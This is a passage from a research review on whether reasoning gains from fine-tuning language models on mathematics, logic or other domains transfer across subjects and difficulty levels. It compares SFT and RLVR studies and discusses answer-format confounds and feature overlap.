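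*Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) reports that after fine-tuning on one task, models tended to lose more performance on a second task when the two tasks shared more components. The researchers used a variant of attribution patching to find each task's top 400 components and measured the overlap for 24 pairs of tasks. The pattern held in all three models. Freezing the shared components during training recovered part of the lost performance, so changes to those components probably caused some of the damage.

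Training on one subject can also raise accuracy in others that share no reasoning features with it. Suppose a model solves a problem in 40% of its attempts and its wrong answers are all different, so the right answer is already its most common one. If training on geometry makes the model favour its most common answer in every subject, accuracy on such problems will rise in every subject. Similarly, if a model often writes its answers in a form the checker can't read, training on any subject can teach it the right format, and its scores will then rise in all of them.

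### Training on mathematics and testing elsewhere

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics alone, one with SFT on a larger model's correct solutions and the other with RLVR on the same problems. The table shows both copies' scores in percent.

| Benchmark | Base model | SFT | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
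| Mathematics (average of four) | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| HeadQA (medicine) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| Non-reasoning tasks (average of four) | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

On the four reasoning benchmarks outside mathematics, the SFT model averages 45.3%. The paper reports an average of 60.0% for the RLVR model, but the model's four scores average 51.0%. Both models improved on the base model's 30.2%, mostly because of ACPBench. On the other three benchmarks, SFT gained an average of 0.9 points and RLVR gained 9.5.

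The clearest difference is on tasks that need little reasoning, where SFT greatly lowered scores. Some of this drop seems to come from answer format. HaluEval tests whether a model can recognise invented claims and normally requires a yes-or-no answer, so guessing should score about 50%. The SFT model scored 2.3%, which suggests that it rarely answered in the expected form. The base model also scored below chance, at 35.7%, so the gain from RLVR, to 40.7%, may also be partly due to format.

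Huan and colleagues also evaluated more than 20 published models and found that those trained with reinforcement learning transferred better. They summarise transfer in an index:

index = 100 × average relative gain elsewhere / average relative gain in mathematics

The index can be misleading when a starting score is low or the gain in mathematics is small. A second SFT model, trained on solutions without long reasoning, has an index of 741.5 for other reasoning tasks, while the RLVR model has 79.6. The SFT model barely improved on most mathematics benchmarks, but its ACPBench score rose from 10.7% to 69.3%, a relative gain of 548%.

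To explain the difference between SFT and RLVR, Huan and colleagues measured how far the models' average activations moved along the two main directions of variation. On mathematics problems, the shift was 19.2 for SFT and 8.5 for RLVR. But on non-reasoning tasks, where performance differed most, the shifts were almost equal, at 38.2 and 36.9, so they don't explain why the SFT model lost 25 points on those tasks while the RLVR model gained 7.5. The cause may lie in directions the measure leaves out.

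Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) report less favourable results in *Breaking Barriers*. They compared 18 published RLVR models with the models they were trained from, using 16 benchmarks in mathematics, code and knowledge-intensive fields such as law, finance and medicine. On average, accuracy rose by 2.9 points in the domains a model had trained on and fell by 3.2 points elsewhere. However, a few models strongly affect both averages. The average change in the training domains becomes −0.2 points if the two largest gains are excluded, and the average elsewhere becomes +1.3 without the three largest losses.

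Their own training runs are more informative. They trained three copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, each on 40,000 problems from one domain. The copy trained on mathematics gained 3.1 points in mathematics but lost 1.8 points over the other two domains combined, improving on code and getting worse on knowledge-intensive questions. The combined figure gives more weight to benchmarks with more problems, so large knowledge tests can outweigh a gain in code. The copy trained on knowledge-intensive questions improved significantly in mathematics but got worse in its own domain.

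Hu, Zhu and colleagues suggest that loosely structured reasoning includes the skills that mathematics requires. A small model may instead lack the facts needed for legal and medical questions, so practising them could improve its reasoning without producing more correct answers. The scoring may also affect the results. The starting version of one finance model scored 3.3% on PubMedQA, which is far too low to measure medical knowledge, since guessing evenly among the possible answers (yes, no and maybe) would score about 33%.

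### Mathematics improves whatever the training

In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 problems from each of four domains. The logic problems involve islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth, and the puzzles cover 36 types. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points, and its last row gives the range of starting scores.

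| Trained on | MATH-500 | GPQA | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |
| Starting score | 36–42% | 8–11% | 20–22% | 2–3% |

Training on logic improved performance on MATH-500 almost as much as training on mathematics did, so nearly all of the gain came from something that isn't specific to mathematical content. That could be a general reasoning ability or the habit of finishing a solution and stating the answer in the right place.

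The GPQA results suggest that the model improved by learning to give answers in the right format. Guessing among four options would score 25%, so a model that starts near 10% must often be failing to give a usable answer. After training on mathematics or logic, the model scored 20% to 22%, which is still below chance, so these gains can't be taken as evidence of better scientific reasoning.

Yang, Wang and colleagues suggest that the base model had been trained on plenty of mathematics but less logic, so any further training could bring out its mathematical ability, while logic had to be learned directly. They leave the mechanism open. It could be a mixture of the two, since a model can benefit from better formatting only on problems it can already solve.

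Training order also mattered. A model trained on mathematics and then science scored 83.3% in mathematics and 40.8% in science. A model trained in the reverse order scored 77.8% and 25.4%. Both models started with the same features and were trained on the same two domains, so the initial overlap between domains can't explain the difference.

Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) measured transfer between narrower subjects in *REASONING GYM*, which introduced a library of more than 100 automatic problem generators. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on one category of problems at a time. Training on algorithmic problems raised the model's algebra score from 23.8% to 52.9% and its geometry score from 0.8% to 23.2%. Training on games raised its algebra score by 21.8 points, although the model barely learned to play the games. Training on algebra raised its scores by 16.6 points in arithmetic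 and 7.2 points on algorithmic problems, but by only 0.8 points on games.

Stojanovski and colleagues attribute part of the early rise in reward during training to a separate reward for correct formatting. Their evaluation counts only correct answers, but a model must still present an answer in a readable form to get credit. A geometry score as low as 0.8% could therefore rise a lot through better formatting. They also trained two models on algebra, arithmetic and geometry together and tested them on the competition problems of Hendrycks and colleagues. The Qwen model improved from 48.5% to 58.2%, but a Llama model of similar size improved only from 45.1% to 46.2%, so how well the same training data seems to transfer can depend on the model.

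### What explains the disagreement?

The starting model probably explains much of how widely gains spread. Broad gains are largest in models that had not yet learned to write long solutions with a clearly marked answer. The model in *Breaking Barriers* had already learned this by imitating DeepSeek-R1, and it gained little outside its training domain. When Hu, Zhu and colleagues instead trained an ordinary Llama instruction model on mathematics, it gained 6.5 points in mathematics and 1.4 elsewhere. They also found that the gap between gains inside and outside the training domain widened during training. We'd expect this if a model first picks up habits that are useful in every domain and then improves at the particular problems it is practising.

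Whether ability appears to transfer also depends on the choice of test. Mathematics and code probably share more with each other than either does with medical questions, which often depend on a fact the model may not know. *Breaking Barriers* therefore agrees with the more optimistic studies about transfer from mathematics to code, and disagrees with them mostly about what counts as another domain.

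None of these results isolates the effect of answer format. Researchers could train a control copy that earns rewards only for readable answers, right or wrong, and subtract its gains from those of the other copies. They could also mark the same solutions with a more lenient grader. If training on logic still raised mathematics scores by almost 25 points, general reasoning would be a much better explanation.

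### From easier to harder problems

Transfer between levels of difficulty is easier to study within one type of problem because the subject stays fixed. In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) generated problems from 40 templates whose complexity can be adjusted, for example by changing the number of sides of a polygon. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with RLVR on 1,000 problems from levels 1 and 2, then tested it on level 3 problems of the same type.

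In logic puzzles about who lives in which house, accuracy rose by 61 points on the training levels and 53 points on the harder level 3, so about 87% of the gain carried over. In geometry, it rose by 31 points on the training levels but only 8 points on level 3, so about 26% carried over. For finding the greatest common divisor, accuracy on level 3 rose from 6% to 10%. On level 5 it stayed at 3%, even when the training problems covered levels 1 to 4.

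Difficulty levels aren't comparable between templates, since adding a house to a puzzle may not increase difficulty by the same amount as adding a side to a polygon. The results therefore don't establish that geometry features are less general than logic features. Sun and colleagues suggest that the model had seen too little spatial reasoning before training. Each model was also trained and tested within the same family of problems, so the experiment measures how far a method extends within that family, not whether training on one subject helps with another.

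Sun and colleagues also trained the model on two skills separately, then tested it on problems that need both. For example, the model trained on finding the greatest common divisor of two integers and on finding the roots of a polynomial, then had to find the greatest common divisor of two polynomials. Training improved the separate skills, sometimes by nearly 70 points, but had no effect on this combination and added only about 6 points on most of the others. The model might have all the features that the combined problem needs and still fail to use the output of one as the input to another, and measuring the overlap between lists of features wouldn't reveal that failure.

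Training can even make a model less flexible. On problems about the rank of a matrix, it raised accuracy by 56 points where the usual method works, but lowered accuracy from 70% to 40% where a different method is needed. If the model reuses the same features on both kinds of problem, that sharing hurts its accuracy on the second kind.

In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) used item response theory and the results of thousands of models to estimate the difficulty of problems in six benchmarks. They divided each benchmark into ten equal groups by difficulty and fine-tuned seven models on one group at a time. Gains were usually largest on groups close in difficulty to the training group and shrank as the difference grew. In MMLU-Pro, which covers many academic subjects, training on the easiest group helped with other easy questions, but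 the benefit faded quickly from about the middle of the range. In a collection of varied reasoning tasks, training on the hardest groups made models worse at easy questions.

This fits hypothesis (b), that sharing falls as problems get harder, but the mix of subjects, which Kordi and colleagues did not keep constant across the groups, could also explain it more simply. If law questions are more common in one group and mathematics questions in another, training on the first may transfer poorly to the second because of the subject. Kordi and colleagues also used small training sets, of about 76 to 1,200 questions, and trained the models with SFT. Training with RLVR might transfer differently. Hase and colleagues had earlier found that training on easy problems improved performance on hard problems nearly as much as training on hard ones did. Kordi and colleagues attribute some of the disagreement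 to Hase and colleagues' use of human measures of difficulty, which correlate poorly with difficulty for models.

### Changing subject and difficulty together

An ideal study would train a model on easy algebra, test it on hard geometry, and compare the result with every other combination of subject and difficulty. Existing studies cover parts of this design.

*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) varies the training domain and the difficulty of the benchmarks. Training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on other domains consistently improved its results on MATH-500, AMC problems and simple programming tasks. Gains were small or negligible on the harder benchmarks, AIME 2024 and LiveCodeBench. Hypothesis (b) predicts this pattern.

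However, better formatting would produce the same pattern. Suppose a model can solve 80% of easy problems and 10% of hard ones, but writes only 70% of its answers in a readable form. It scores 56% on the easy problems and 7% on the hard ones. If training on any domain makes every answer readable, the scores rise to 80% and 10%. The gain is 24 points on easy problems and 3 on hard ones, with no change in reasoning at all. To correct for this, researchers could compare each gain with the gain from training directly on the target:

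transfer ratio = gain from training on another subject / gain from training on the target subject

In Yang, Wang and colleagues' experiment, the ratio is 0.94 (24.2 / 25.7) from logic to mathematics and 0.12 (9.0 / 76.6) from mathematics to logic.

*Limits of Difficulty Scaling* compares models trained on GSM8K's grade-school word problems, on competition problems of all five levels, and on only those of levels 1 to 3. The table shows their percent accuracy on competition problems with numerical answers.

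| Test problems | Model size | GSM8K | All levels | Levels 1–3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra, level 3 | 1.5 billion | 67.9 | 51.3 | 57.0 |
| Algebra, level 3 | 3 billion | 75.6 | 68.9 | 66.8 |
| Geometry, level 3 | 1.5 billion | 46.0 | 52.0 | 46.0 |
| Geometry, level 3 | 3 billion | 50.0 | 46.0 | 48.0 |
| Number theory, level 2 | 1.5 billion | 44.3 | 44.3 | 43.0 |
| Number theory, level 2 | 3 billion | 63.3 | 65.8 | 60.8 |

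In *Limits of Difficulty Scaling*, training on grade-school problems gave the best algebra results, ahead of training on competition problems that included algebra. It had no consistent advantage in geometry or number theory. Perhaps word problems give practice in setting up and solving equations, which competition algebra also requires. But the geometry scores are all multiples of 2%, which suggests that the test had only 50 problems, so a difference of 4 points would be two problems. None of the three training sets was limited to one subject at one level, so the paper can't show whether training on easy algebra helps with hard geometry.

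*Atomic Thinking of LLMs* reports that training on algebra significantly improved performance in other fields of mathematics, often more than training in the target field did. This suggests that algebra training strengthens a general ability. But in some fields, training on easy problems made models worse at harder ones, which suggests that gains at one level of difficulty may not carry over to the next. Transfer from geometry also seems possible. *Milestones over Outcome* (2026) trained models that process both images and text on geometry alone, rewarding correct intermediate steps. On a general reasoning test, the larger model improved from 16.5% to 20.0% and the smaller one from 12.5% to 19.5%.

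The best-controlled evidence on subjects within mathematics comes from *Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic* (2026). Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues fine-tuned models on worked solutions that shared either the topic or the method of the target problems. One of their two designs pairs each of two topics, number theory and geometry, with each of two methods. One method is the pigeonhole principle, which implies that if ten objects go in nine boxes, at least two must share a box. The other is counting the complement, meaning the cases one doesn't want.

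For geometry problems that use the pigeonhole principle, the same-method training set is number theory problems that use the pigeonhole principle, and the same-topic set is geometry problems that use complements. Each of the four sets serves once as the same-method source and once as the same-topic source, so if one set contains better solutions, that advantage helps both sides equally and cancels out of the overall comparison. The other design does the same for probability and combinatorics with two different methods. Five models and four targets in each design give 40 comparisons, and training on the same method did better in all of them.

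This is good evidence that a method can transfer between geometry and number theory, and it suggests that subject may be the wrong way to divide up reasoning. A pigeonhole feature would be general across subjects but specialised by technique, so it isn't clearly either a process feature or a content feature under hypothesis (c). However, solutions that use the same method also share wording, such as "at least two" or "subtract from the total", which may explain some of the advantage. Goudarzi and colleagues crossed topic with method but not with difficulty, so it is unknown whether the advantage holds for problems whose method is hard to recognise.

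### A gap between subjects need not be a gap in reasoning

If a model does better in number theory than in geometry after the same training, it may simply know more number theory. In *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, Yang, Gao and Wu (2025) tried to separate knowledge from reasoning by asking 15 models to answer questions immediately and then again after writing out their reasoning. They treated accuracy on the immediate answers as a measure of knowledge and the change in accuracy after reasoning as the contribution of reasoning.

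On MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, reasoning raised accuracy by an average of 19.0 points in mathematics, 11.5 in physics and 8.6 in chemistry. It made almost no difference in psychology and sociology, and it lowered accuracy by 3.0 points in political science. Reasoning corrects some wrong answers but also makes some right ones wrong. A seven-billion-parameter Qwen model corrected 36.5% of its wrong answers and changed 11.4% of its right ones to wrong, for a net gain of 4.0 points.

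The same reasoning ability can produce different gains because the gain depends on both these rates and how often the model's immediate answers are right. Suppose a model corrects 40% of its wrong answers and spoils 10% of its right ones in every subject. If its immediate answers are right 30% of the time in geometry, reasoning adds 0.4 × 70 − 0.1 × 30 = 25 points. If they are right 80% of the time in number theory, it adds 0.4 × 20 − 0.1 × 80 = 0. A researcher who looked only at the gains might wrongly conclude that the model can reason about geometry but not about number theory.

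The separation is only approximate. A model that immediately answers 86 + 15 has done some computation, and a written solution can help it recall a theorem as well as apply one. MMLU also doesn't show how the balance between knowledge and reasoning differs between subjects within mathematics. Still, the method could improve a transfer study. If training on geometry doesn't improve a model's performance in number theory, researchers could supply the theorems each problem needs and test again. If the training helped only when the theorems were supplied, that would mean the reasoning had transferred but the knowledge was missing.

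### The missing experiment

No published study seems to have measured feature overlap between mathematical subjects before training and then tested whether it predicts transfer at each level of difficulty. The fine-tuning study of 24 task pairs did part of this, but its tasks weren't arranged by subject and difficulty, and the overlap was associated with harm. Related work exists on translation between languages. *Linguistic Neuron Overlap Patterns to Facilitate Cross-lingual Transfer on Low-resource Languages* (2025) uses shared neurons to choose a bridge language that can help a model with a language it has seen little of. Arabic shares more neurons with Hebrew than with Swahili. The paper recommends giving more weight to neurons in the middle layers than to those in the last layers.

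A manageable version for mathematics could use algebra, geometry and number theory problems at two levels of difficulty. Researchers would first measure feature overlap between the six groups of problems in the model before this training. They would then train one copy on each group and test every copy on all six, which gives 30 transfer results between different groups. A seventh copy, rewarded only for format, would show how much each score rises without better reasoning.

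Overlap alone can't predict all 30 results, because it is the same in both directions while transfer often isn't. Between logic and mathematics, for example, Yang, Wang and colleagues found a ratio of 0.94 in one direction and 0.12 in the other. Ablation can provide a separate prediction for each direction, and Han and colleagues have used it on neurons for broader domains.

They would also need to test whether overlap predicts transfer better than simpler measures, such as similar wording, shared methods and the model's starting accuracy. Low overlap would be weak evidence against transfer, since *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found that even variants of one task shared only 30% to 66% of their most important connections on average.

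Under (a), a general core, the transfer ratio between subjects should be about as high for hard problems as for easy ones. Under (b), it should fall along with overlap as problems get harder. Under (c), the overlap between process features should predict transfer better than total overlap does. Researchers could record these predictions before training any of the copies, so they can't choose the overlap measure that fits the results.
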